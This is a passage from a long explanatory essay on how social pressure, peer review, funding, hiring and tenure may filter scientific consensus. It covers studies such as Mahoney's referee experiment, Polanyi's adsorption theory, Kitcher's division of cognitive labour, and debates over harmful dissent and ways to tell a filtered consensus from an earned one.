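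Some blocking may still have happened. A scientist can referee papers without editing a journal, and the study has no record of who refereed what. The stars' co-authors may also have helped keep outsiders out. In the subfields of the most cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors sat on NIH panels, but fell by about 7% where more of them did. The fall is estimated from a small number of subfields, and the true change could easily be zero.

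It is also unclear whether the outsiders disagreed with anyone. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the new papers radically displaced older work in the subfield and found none. A scientist may also avoid a topic just because someone brilliant is likely to find the answer first, which is ordinary competition. So the study is strong evidence that a dominant figure affects who works on a subject and which ideas they bring to it, but weak evidence that scientists are penalised for dissent.

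Science as a whole may not have gained much from the newcomers either. They did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subject replaced work in the subjects they came from. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they call the effect on social welfare ambiguous, partly because a strong leader can help a young field settle on shared methods.

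### Do older scientists resist new theories?

The star-death study supports Planck's principle less than its title suggests. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for older ones. If ageing scientists were the main obstacle to new ideas, we would expect a larger effect when older stars died.

Most direct tests of the principle have also gone against it. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that age made little difference to which British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. They tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, according to Hektoen International. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) ran a similar test on economic historians and cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history. Younger scholars were more likely to accept it, but year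 of birth explained less than 10% of the variation. Azoulay and colleagues also list a 1995 study by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker among the tests that gave the principle little support.

An effect of this size may still matter. Suppose half of a field accepts a theory, with 65% support among the younger half and 35% among the older half. Age group would then explain only 9% of the variation in acceptance, but most people would call the 30-point difference a generation gap. Age can therefore be a poor predictor of one scientist's view and still affect how quickly opinion shifts across a field.

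*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* describes a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, "arguably" because their jobs were more secure. If that explanation is right, Planck was wrong that older scientists are more resistant to new ideas, and younger geologists had reason to conform, as we would expect if social pressure filters research. However, the explanation is a guess about motives, and the older geologists may just have known more about the problems with the previous theory.

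All three theories in these tests won acceptance, which limits what the tests can show. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists have a great deal to lose by resisting a revolutionary theory once it has emerged, and that social pressure may matter more in everyday research. Age does seem to matter in everyday research. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to build on them. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, also find that young scientists are more open to new ideas, but that mid-career scientists' own ideas spread further because they are better connected.

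The largest such study, by Lingfei Wu and colleagues, covers 12.5 million scientists. It counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the older work in the field. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that scientists' papers become less disruptive as they age, but more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways. The papers they cite also get older, by about a month for each year the scientist ages, or only about two and a half years over a 30-year career.

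Wu and colleagues also compared preprints with the versions that journals later published, and concluded that older reviewers push younger authors to cite older work. This is a measurable effect of peer review on what papers contain, but an author who adds a reference to a classic paper at a reviewer's request can still disagree with it.

Critics dispute the measure of disruption, most bluntly in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026). An earlier analysis of references, *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012), found that senior authors cited more old foundational works but in general did not fall behind their juniors. It covered only core journals, so it could have missed older scientists who had moved to lesser ones.

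### Referees and unwelcome results

The best way to isolate the effect of disagreement is to send referees the same study with different results. The psychologist Michael Mahoney did this in 1977 with 75 referees for a journal of behavioural psychology. The manuscript was about whether rewarding people for an activity makes them less interested in it, a question on which behaviourists had a known view. Every referee read the same description of the methods, but some versions reported results that supported the behaviourist view and others reported results that contradicted it.

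Mahoney's referees rated the methods 4.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, when they liked the results and 2.4 when they disliked them, although the methods were identical. Mahoney had also accidentally left a small error in the manuscript. About 71% of the referees who disliked the results noticed it, compared with 25% of those who liked them. So some of the objections from referees who disliked the results were valid. These referees read more carefully, and a more careful reading usually makes a paper look worse.

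In 1993 Jonathan Koehler found the same tendency in science graduate students and in working scientists, a mix of parapsychologists and sceptics who judged studies of extrasensory perception. Students and scientists rated studies more highly when they agreed with their beliefs. The difference was larger for general verdicts, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. This suggests that journals could reduce the bias by asking referees narrower questions.

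These referees behaved much like the reviewer in the earlier calculation, who trusts a laboratory less when it reports a surprising result. Koehler noted that Bayesian reasoning might justify the pattern he found. Either way, the penalty falls on disagreement, because the versions Mahoney sent out did not differ in novelty or quality. Both experiments are limited, though, because they are old and used unusual groups. Mahoney had only about 15 referees for each version, all from one school of psychology, and few scientific disputes are as polarised as the one over extrasensory perception. The experiments show that referees can penalise disagreement, but they do not measure how many papers are rejected because of it.

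Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and a total of 808 were eventually published, there or elsewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to outside referees.

Even if the journals had picked 62 of the 808 papers by lottery, they would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time, because they rejected nearly everything. The result is a little worse than that comparison implies, because papers in leading journals get extra attention, which should have given the accepted papers an advantage. For ordinary papers the journals did much better than a lottery, since the manuscripts that referees rated more highly went on to get more citations. Siler and colleagues therefore show that editors are poor at spotting exceptional papers,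 but not that editors are biased against them, since the study did not measure whether the 14 papers contradicted anything the editors believed.

Other evidence suggests that novelty improves a paper's chances of acceptance. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that authors rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of papers was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Among papers with equally enthusiastic referees, editors favoured the more novel ones.

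The journals favoured conventional papers even more. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured conventionality separately, by how common a paper's typical combination of journals was, and the most conventional fifth had an advantage of 19.9 points. A paper can score highly on both measures if it adds a few unusual combinations to an otherwise familiar set, and these papers generally did best.

This result is weak evidence that journals treat dissenters well, for two reasons. The researchers could not trace nearly half of the papers that *Cell*, one of the leading journals, had rejected. If the most novel rejected papers were also the hardest to trace, the results would overstate how readily the journals accepted novel work. The measure also has little to do with disagreement, because someone who refutes a field's main theory with the field's own methods will cite the usual journals and count as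 conventional.

### Grants

Grant reviewers have to judge work that nobody has done yet, which may make them harder on novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom that explains how this could happen without any bias. A reviewer who thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being right will see a proposal to test it as a poor bet. But suppose the researcher has already run an experiment, and its result is 20 times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong. The reviewer should then be 69% confident in the idea, and could recommend the paper even though they would have turned down the proposal.

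Teplitskiy and colleagues report that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects they fail to get funded. A reviewer who thinks an idea is unlikely to be true can therefore stop a researcher from collecting the evidence that would have changed the reviewer's mind.

In 2016 Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl published an experiment on how reviewers treat novel proposals. A leading medical school invited short research proposals on a disease, and the experimenters randomly assigned 150 of them to 142 expert evaluators, who did not know who had written them. Evaluators gave lower scores to the proposals with the most unusual combinations of medical keywords, which was the study's measure of novelty. The most novel proposals also won funding less often than moderately novel ones, even though the applicants' track records were similar.

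Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, cites this experiment as part of the evidence for a "mediocrity bias" in science funding. The experiment cannot establish that this bias exists, though it may. Evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores, but there was no sign that they objected to proposals for contradicting their own views. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which ones worked. Very novel ideas may fail more often, in which case the lower scores would be partly correct. The experiment does rule out the common explanation that reviewers are just favouring famous names.

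The evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Danielle Li (2017) found the opposite at the NIH. She studied about 100,000 grant applications from 1992 to 2005, and treated an application as close to a reviewer's own work if the reviewer had cited the applicant. To measure favouritism, she compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. To measure quality, she traced publications related to each application, even if it had failed.

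Li found that reviewers favoured applications close to their own work but were also better at judging their quality. The benefit of this expertise slightly outweighed the harm from the bias, so banning reviewers from assessing work close to their own would make the panel fairer but probably lead it to fund slightly worse research.

The two studies may disagree because the evaluators in Boudreau's experiment did not know who the applicants were. An expert who reads an anonymous proposal in their own area mostly notices its flaws, whereas an NIH reviewer may also know and respect the applicant, or want the subject to get funding. Li's measure of quality is also questionable, because a popular subject will attract more citations whether or not it deserves more money.

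Li used citations to measure how close reviewers were to an applicant's subject. Scientists often cite their rivals, so closeness does not imply agreement, and her result does not estimate homophily as the tenure model defines it. But the pattern she found would hurt a minority whose work is far from that of everyone on the panel. A panel of amyloid researchers would be inclined to fund amyloid proposals and good at picking the best ones. A proposal about viruses would not benefit from this bias, and the panel would be less likely to notice if it was excellent.

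### Hiring, changing field and tenure

Hunter Wapman and colleagues (2022) analysed nearly 300,000 faculty members at 368 American universities over ten years. One-fifth of the universities had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates, and five had trained about one in eight. Few professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them.

Concentrated hiring can give one side of a dispute far more influence than its number of departments would suggest. Suppose that a fifth of universities train 80% of professors and all teach one theory, while the rest teach its rival. Then four in five universities teach the rival, but only one in five new professors has learned it. This happens only if the leading departments agree, and often they do not. If they disagree, concentrated hiring will spread their disagreements across the country.

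Wapman and colleagues had no data on what anyone believed, so they cannot show that anyone was penalised for disagreeing. They also cannot show that hiring committees were unfair to people from less prestigious universities, because the leading departments may attract stronger students or train them better. But their data make one part of the filter more plausible, since a bias in admissions at a few dozen departments could affect an entire field.

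Researchers can also bring a new view into a field by moving there from another one. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied such moves in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed nearly 26 million papers and measured the size of each move by how much a paper's references differed from those in the author's earlier work. Of the papers that stayed closest to their authors' previous work, 7.4% reached the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest.

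Researchers who are doing badly may be more likely to change topics, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who had relied on someone else's paper that a journal later retracted, and who therefore had an outside reason to move. These researchers also moved further from their earlier work and had less impact. Scientists who switched to studying COVID-19 had less impact too, even though the pandemic made newcomers welcome and the subject attracted enormous attention.

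Hostility is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Newcomers to a subject lack experience, contacts and a sense of which problems are worth working on, so their work may be less useful at first. Some readers may also ignore good papers by people they have never heard of. A low citation count could reflect either explanation. The outsiders in the star-death study did very well by comparison, perhaps because only those with something valuable to offer thought it worth entering the field.

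Whatever its cause, this penalty gives dissenters a good reason to keep quiet and stay in their field. A researcher whose views are unwelcome in one field can move to another, but will probably do less influential work there, at least for a while.

Tenure is supposed to free researchers from pressure to conform. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American faculty members in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. About two-thirds started at least one new topic after tenure, and nearly all continued at least one old topic. Their work became more novel, as measured by unusual combinations of cited journals, but fewer of their papers reached the top 5% by citations.

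We would expect this if researchers play safe until they have a permanent job and then take more risks. But the evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks, because novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break around the year of tenure, whereas the number of papers people published changed abruptly. A sudden change in what people feel free to study could still show up gradually, since a new line of research takes years to produce papers. Or people may become more adventurous as they gain experience, with or without tenure. Tripodi and colleagues say that their analysis is correlational.

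The fall in citations has at least two explanations as well. Riskier research should fail more often, and colleagues may be slow to appreciate unfamiliar work. Among those who started a new topic, though, papers on it did better than the papers they were still writing on their old ones. That doesn't look like a general penalty on novelty, and it suggests that some of the decline came from old topics running dry. (It does not contradict the pivot penalty, because most new topics were probably not far from the old ones.)

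These findings don't show that professors become more willing to contradict their colleagues after tenure. A professor can use a permanent job to try new methods or study a new organ without questioning anything their colleagues believe. The sample also includes only people who got tenure, so if committees had turned away the most unorthodox candidates, their work would not appear in the results. In the survey by Clark and colleagues, tenured and untenured psychologists censored themselves almost equally.

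## When is a field right to shut ideas out?

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who later became a philosopher, made one of the best-known defences of scientific orthodoxy. His colleagues had wrongly dismissed his own theory, but he thought they had behaved as scientists should.

### Polanyi's adsorption theory

From 1914 Polanyi developed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas sticks to a solid such as charcoal. He proposed that the surface attracts gas across a distance of several molecules. The gas then piles up in layers, much as gravity makes the air densest near the ground, and condenses into liquid where the pull is strong enough. If a gas at temperature T has pressure p, and would normally condense at pressure p₀, it condenses wherever the pull is at least

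ε = RT ln(p₀/p)

where R is the gas constant. Polanyi assumed that temperature and the molecules in between do not affect the pull. A chemist could therefore measure adsorption at one temperature and predict it at others, and Polanyi found that such predictions worked.

Physicists had recently concluded that the forces between molecules are electrical. The first layer of gas should largely screen an electrical force, leaving little to hold a second layer. A rival theory by the American chemist Irving Langmuir avoided this problem because it involved only one layer. When Polanyi presented his theory in Berlin, Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber told him that he had ignored what physicists knew about the structure of matter.

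In 1930 Polanyi and the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that the relevant forces are not screened in this way. Most chemists still ignored Polanyi's theory for about twenty more years. Chemists now use versions of it for porous materials such as activated carbon, and Langmuir's theory for many other surfaces.

In a 1963 essay in *Science*, Polanyi wrote that he did not think this "miscarriage of the scientific method" could have been avoided. He argued that researchers need a shared view of how the world works, and have to presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they cannot find the mistake. If they took every anomaly seriously, they would spend their time chasing errors, and journals would fill with nonsense. He accepted that enforcing this shared view would sometimes suppress a correct theory.

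This is a good defence of what happened before 1930, when the objection came from the best physics available, but a much weaker one of the next twenty years, when the objection had been answered and people had stopped looking. Polanyi was also luckier than many dissenters, because he did important work on other subjects and had a distinguished career. Someone with only one unpopular idea might have left science and never written the essay. He admitted that he would not have developed the theory if he had known more physics at the time, which suggests that a field can benefit from people who do not share its assumptions.

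### Commitment and scarce attention

Kuhn thought that commitment to a paradigm also helps researchers discover its faults. Researchers who don't keep reopening basic questions can study a narrow range of problems in great detail, which gives them the precise expectations they need to notice when something is slightly wrong. For example, Mercury's orbit turns by about 574 arcseconds a century, and under Newton's theory the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these. Astronomers could notice the remaining 43 arcseconds, about an eightieth of a degree, only because they had spent generations working out the consequences of Newton's theory. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity.

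But commitment to a theory also affects how researchers respond to an anomaly. Astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet near the Sun that would reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory. This was reasonable, since the same approach had led them to Neptune, but somebody also had to consider that the theory might be wrong.

A simpler argument for filtering is that most dissenting claims are wrong and experts have limited time. Suppose dissenters make 200 claims, of which 2 are right, and a researcher needs six months to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 100 years of work, or 50 years for each correct claim. If experts first reject anything that seems to conflict with well-established results, and this removes 95% of the wrong claims and half of the right ones, about 11 claims remain, including 1 correct one. Checking those would take five and a half years.

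The field has lost a good idea but saved more than 90 years of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how important the idea was and whether its author can return with better evidence. Authors usually can after a journal rejects their paper, but they may not be able to if the field refuses to employ them.

### How many people should work on the less likely theory?

If every scientist works on the theory that seems most likely to be true, they will all work on the same one, even if it seems only slightly more likely than its rivals. Kitcher argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can often do better by dividing its efforts.

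Suppose exactly one of two theories is true. The favourite has a 70% chance and the rival 30%, and 20 scientists are available. If n of them work on the true theory, the chance that they succeed in developing it is 1 − e^(−0.1n). This is about 10% with one person, 45% with six and 75% with fourteen. With n people on the favourite, the community's chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.1n)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.1(20 − n)))

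| Scientists on the favourite | Scientists on the rival | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 19 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 17 | 3 | 65.0% |
| 14 | 6 | 66.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 63.2% |

The twentieth person on the favourite adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of success, because 19 others are already working on it. The first person on the rival adds nearly 3 points. Even an equal split is better than putting everyone on the favourite.

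Kitcher gives a formula for the best number to put on the favourite. If N is the number of scientists, k is how quickly extra people help (0.1 here), and p₁ and p₂ are the two chances, it is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

This gives 14.2. In this example, putting 90% of the field on the favourite would be best if the favourite had about an 83% chance. Amyloid's estimated share of Alzheimer's research spending in 2015 was roughly 90%. If the rival's chance fell below about 13%, nobody should work on the rival.

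The answer changes if a theory needs a critical mass of researchers, which Kitcher represents with an S-shaped curve. Suppose a true theory is certain to succeed if all 20 people work on it, but has less than a 1% chance with only one. Putting everyone on the favourite then succeeds 70% of the time, while the 14–6 split succeeds only 61% of the time. A lone dissenter helps little in such a field, but a laboratory head who can move a whole group may make a rival theory viable.

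The model also overstates the case for dissent in large fields. With 100 scientists and the original curve, it would assign 27 to a rival with only a 1% chance of being true. This is because 73 people can develop the favourite almost as well as 100, and the model includes no other work for the remaining 27. In reality, they could work on another problem, and there may be dozens of rivals with a 1% chance, too many for each to get a quarter of the field's staff.

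A scientist can work on a theory without believing it, so a field can have both a consensus and a useful division of labour. Kitcher mentions Alexander du Toit, one of the few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move continents. Du Toit's choice may have been unreasonable if he was judging only which theory the evidence favoured, but geology was probably better off because a few people made the same one.

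### Can competition for credit produce a good split?

No central authority assigns scientists to theories, so a few of them need some other reason to work on the less likely one. Kitcher suggests that ambition might provide it. If there is a prize for success, and everyone who worked on the successful theory has an equal chance of winning it, a crowded theory becomes less attractive because each person working on it has a smaller chance of winning.

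This does not work in the example above. With all 20 people on the favourite, each has a 3.0% chance of the prize. One person switching to the rival would have a 2.9% chance, so nobody switches. If people were instead rewarded for how much they added to the chance of success, they would settle with 14 on the favourite and 6 on the rival. The first person to switch would then get nearly three times the reward of the twentieth person on the favourite.

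In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens argues that science already has a suitable reward system. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and others get little or nothing, however close they were. Strevens thinks this encourages scientists to divide themselves between research programmes in a way that benefits society. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he examined how the rule can fail.

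These models assume that scientists know how many people are working on each programme and how likely each is to succeed. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions qualitatively changed the models' behaviour. Romero (2017) adds that the argument depends on published findings being replicable, and that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking them because confirming someone else's discovery earns little credit. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that how news of a discovery spreads can also affect who gets the credit. This could particularly disadvantage dissenters if few people read their work.

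An even more important assumption for a filtered field is that everyone can recognise a correct answer. The ImageNet contest nearly met this assumption, so researchers who had kept working on neural networks could expect a reward if they succeeded. Polanyi could not expect one, because his colleagues did not recognise that his theory was successful. A scientist who expects the same response has little reason to risk pursuing an unpopular idea. Competition for credit is therefore least likely to protect dissent where the tests are weak, which is also where the tenure model implies that filtering does the most harm.

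### When dissent does harm

Some dissent does more damage than wasting time, because its sponsors want to delay government action. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies promoted research that questioned the dangers of smoking, and how other industries later used similar methods against environmental regulation, including action on climate change. In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott quotes the line "doubt is our product" from a tobacco industry memo. A company can delay government action without persuading any scientists, as long as the public thinks that scientists disagree.

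In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015), Biddle and Leuschner argue that such dissent can also harm research itself. Their main example concerns the "hockey stick" graph, which shows a sharp rise in northern hemisphere temperatures in the twentieth century. Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the graph in 1998 and extended it the next year. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, published criticisms of its data and statistics in 2003 and 2005.

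In June 2005 the US congressman Joe Barton wrote to Mann, citing a newspaper article about the criticisms and demanding his funding sources, his computer code and an account of how his work had been reviewed. Mann said replying took a lot of time and required legal advice. He and other climate scientists also received threats. Biddle and Leuschner suggest that such treatment may lead researchers to avoid some subjects or understate their conclusions. They cite studies that found Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise. But scientists may also have been cautious because they generally dislike raising false alarms. Biddle and Leuschner accept that the effect of the attacks needs more research.

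The criticisms of the graph had some basis, although Biddle and Leuschner treat them as baseless. In 2006 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that Mann's statistical method could bias the shape of the graph but made little difference to the result. The panel had high confidence in the temperature record for the previous 400 years and less in the record for earlier centuries. So dissent can contain a valid point and still do damage because of how politicians use it.

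### Can anyone identify harmful dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis harms research if it meets all of these conditions:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

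Research that denied the dangers of smoking meets all four conditions, but a badly argued attack on Einstein's theory of relativity does not, because no powerful industry would benefit from it and physicists can ignore it.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply that such criteria do not reliably identify harmful dissent, and Miller explains their objections in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*. The claim that HIV does not cause AIDS is bad for the companies that sell AIDS drugs, so it does not favour producers over the public. Yet Furman, in *The Fight against Doubt*, attributes 330,000 avoidable deaths in South Africa to the policies of President Thabo Mbeki, who distrusted mainstream scientists and consulted people who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

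This makes Biddle and Leuschner's test much less useful, though it does not refute them, because they say only that dissent is harmful if it meets their conditions, not that all harmful dissent meets them. Looking at who paid for the research does not solve the problem either. Furman notes that Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, so a ban on financial interests would also exclude some of the majority's best-known supporters.

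The second condition seems the most promising because outsiders can sometimes check it without knowing anyone's motives. Bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, resembles the hormone oestrogen. Biddle and Leuschner report that 90% of government-funded studies linked low doses to harmful effects, while no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry's studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which is a serious flaw whoever paid for the work. However, Elliott notes that some researchers still think it wrong to dismiss dissenting views on such chemicals out of hand.

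De Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that the two sides may disagree about whether someone has broken a standard. The dispute over the hockey stick graph was partly about which patterns in the data were signal and which noise. If the majority alone decides such questions, it can exclude a critic for disagreeing with it and call the disagreement a breach of standards.

Miller proposes a narrower requirement, that a study's standards must at least allow it to reach an unwelcome result. In one experiment, nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. The researcher, who worked for the industry, ended the next experiment after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. People can see the flaw in that design whether or not they share the majority's theory.

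Miller also counts dissent as inappropriate if it would distribute risks unfairly or arose through a politically illegitimate process. He argues that value judgements are part of how scientists decide what to accept, so a claim that rests on flawed values is itself flawed. These are good reasons for a government to be careful about acting on a claim, but poor reasons for scientists to think it false, because a company that wants to expose the public to an unfair risk may still have its facts right.

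In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that targeting dissent as an obstacle to public policy is "misguided and dangerous". They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that bad dissent has less influence. As Elliott says, this would take a long time, and journalists and officials have to decide now whom to listen to. They can give less weight to a badly designed study without silencing its author.

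### What would healthy criticism look like?

The philosopher Helen Longino thinks that a community's knowledge is only as good as the criticism it has survived. Rolin (2021) lists Longino's four norms for a scientific community. It should have recognised places to publish criticism, respond to that criticism, share some standards for judging it, and give people intellectual authority on roughly equal terms. (Longino calls this last norm "tempered" equality, since it still allows for differences in expertise.)

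A field could break these norms without banning anyone. Physicists who wanted to discuss quantum foundations in the 1970s had a typed newsletter, but most of their colleagues did not respond to it. The norms also apply to dissenters, who should change their views or arguments when others answer them. A tobacco company that repeated a refuted claim for decades would break this norm. Miller notes that it is difficult to decide who should judge whether a critic has ignored a good answer or has good reason to remain unconvinced.

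Longino also says that a community must cultivate dissent, not just tolerate it. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, objects that this seems to require cultivating racist scientists, and argues that their odious moral views are reason enough to marginalise them. This moral reason for excluding them does not depend on whether doing so would help the field find the truth.

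Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, gives a more selective answer in *Social Empiricism* (2001). She wants science policymakers to support a variety of theories, provided each has had some empirical success. She also wants them to judge how well the whole community divides its efforts instead of how well each scientist reasons. Chemists in the 1920s had good grounds for thinking that Polanyi's account of the forces in adsorption was impossible, but Solomon's approach would have given them a reason to keep somebody working on his theory, because it could predict how adsorption changes with temperature.

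## How can a filtered consensus be told from an earned one?

A survey that finds 90% agreement in a field doesn't show how its members came to agree. An outsider can look for other evidence, such as what members believed when they joined, what competent people outside it think, and what happened to those who disagreed. All of this evidence is ambiguous, because a true theory also loses its opponents over time, and committees turn down weak researchers whatever they believe. A test therefore helps only if its result is more likely in a filtered field than in one where evidence persuaded people.

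### Following people through their careers

The most direct test is to ask new doctoral students what they believe, then ask the same people again ten years later, including those who have left the field. Suppose 60% of a cohort accept a theory at the start, and ten years later 90% of those still in the field accept it. If 60% of those who stayed had accepted it at the start, the whole rise came from people changing their minds. If 90% of them had, it all came from who stayed, and if 75% had, each accounted for half.

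A large contribution from selection suggests filtering, but doubters may also leave because the theory is right and their projects keep failing. It would help to check whether doubters leave more often than believers who did equally well at something unrelated to the theory, such as an exam in laboratory methods. Publication records are a poor choice for this because a filter may already have affected them. The studies of philosophers and economics students described earlier fall short of this design, mainly because they did not follow the people who left. A large contribution from persuasion doesn't show that the consensus was earned either, since people may change their minds to fit in.

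Another test is to list everyone who dissented in print at some date before the dispute was settled, and compare their later careers with those of similar colleagues in the majority. If dissenters lost their posts more often but did good work in other fields, incompetence probably doesn't explain the losses. If they did badly everywhere, they may have been poor researchers, or their reputations may have hurt them in other fields too.

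*Clouding climate science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2023) compared scientists who reject the consensus on climate change with those who wrote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report. The dissenters did not form a coherent network. People with a workable rival theory usually find each other, as the Bayesians did, so the lack of a network is slight evidence against the idea that climate scientists have shut out a promising research programme. But a very effective filter could also stop such a network from forming.

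### Asking people outside the field

Researchers in neighbouring fields can often follow a field's evidence without depending on that field for jobs or grants. If they are much more doubtful than the insiders, that is a warning sign that social pressure has filtered the consensus. But they may just know less or share prior beliefs of their own, and the disagreement doesn't show which group is wrong.

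Whether researchers in neighbouring fields use a field's results may be more informative than their opinions of it. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, measured how far ideas in biomedicine spread beyond the groups that started them. One of their examples is a 2002 paper from Piero Anversa's group, which supported the idea that stem cells could repair damaged hearts. It received 55% of its 887 citations within five years, and later citations did not come from more distant groups. Other laboratories could not reproduce the group's early work, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy, part of a line of work that won a Nobel Prize, received only 12% of its 2,469 citations in its first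 five years, but increasingly distant groups cited it over time.

Kang and colleagues then followed 28,504 small subfields. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations fell exceptionally sharply over two years. Among the tenth of subfields whose ideas had spread least between groups of people, 22.5% had collapsed by age 20, compared with 9.1% of the tenth whose ideas had spread most. Spreading to new people protected a subfield more than spreading to new topics did, which makes sense because a sound treatment for breast cancer need not interest heart specialists.

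This is useful but fairly weak evidence about any one field. More than three-quarters of the subfields that spread least had not collapsed. A fall in citations also doesn't prove that an idea was wrong, because researchers may have solved the problem and moved on.

Comparing communities that developed apart, with their own teachers and journals, can also help. If they reach the same conclusion, local social pressure is a less likely explanation. If they disagree despite having the same data, something besides the data is affecting at least one of them. Miller cites research that found American and Italian physicists interpreted gravitational-wave data differently because they had different standards of evidence. The comparison fails if one community copied the other's textbooks, and it is getting harder to make because researchers in most countries now read the same English-language journals.

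### Asking in private

In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report by leading geneticists on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The geneticists disagreed considerably about what doses were safe, but the report concealed this. According to historical research cited by Miller, they feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

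An anonymous poll would have exposed that disagreement. A researcher asks members of a field the same question both anonymously and under their own names. If support for the majority view drops when respondents are anonymous, some of them are censoring themselves. But part of the gap may come from people using words differently. A physicist may sincerely endorse a theory in print as the best basis for further work, and say in private that it probably isn't true.

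A small gap between what researchers say in private and in public rules out widespread silence about doubts, but not selection. If a field has admitted only people who already believe the consensus, they will give the same answer in both settings.

### Waiting for a shock

A consensus can be tested by watching how the field responds when a powerful figure dies, a new funder appears or someone invents a better instrument. If the field's research changes quickly after a leader dies, without important new evidence, the leader was probably holding some work back. The study of star scientists' deaths found such a change, but it couldn't separate the effect of social pressure from that of ordinary reluctance to compete with a star. If nothing changes, the leader may have had little influence, or the leader's former students may now hold all the posts.

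When a consensus changes after a new instrument arrives, it is harder to tell whether the old consensus was filtered, because the instrument brings new evidence. People who abandon a theory after seeing that evidence may be behaving as they should. It then matters whether the dissenters could have obtained similar evidence earlier, and whether anyone refused them the means to do so.

### Answered, or merely not cited?

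Researchers who reject a dissenting argument can reply to it or ignore it. An outsider can find out which they did by asking the dissenters to name their best paper, listing the later papers that ought to address it, and counting how many do.

Surgeons sometimes remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of the references in 51 studies of patients who had this operation. The studies' authors cited each other heavily, but only two citations went to a paper that questioned whether the operation works. That looks bad, because a study of an operation should normally mention doubts about its value. But the people who did the analysis, and who call the pattern a "frenzy of mutual citation", share those doubts.

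Researchers may also stop citing an argument because someone has refuted it. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* compares 224 climate contrarians with 224 prominent climate scientists, and finds that the scientists had 17 times the citation authority. We would expect this gap if the contrarians' work is poor, but also if their colleagues are ignoring good work. Work that does get cited may only be dismissed, so somebody has to read the replies to see whether they answer the argument. A dissenter and a member of the majority may disagree about whether a reply is adequate.

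### Measuring consensus from citations

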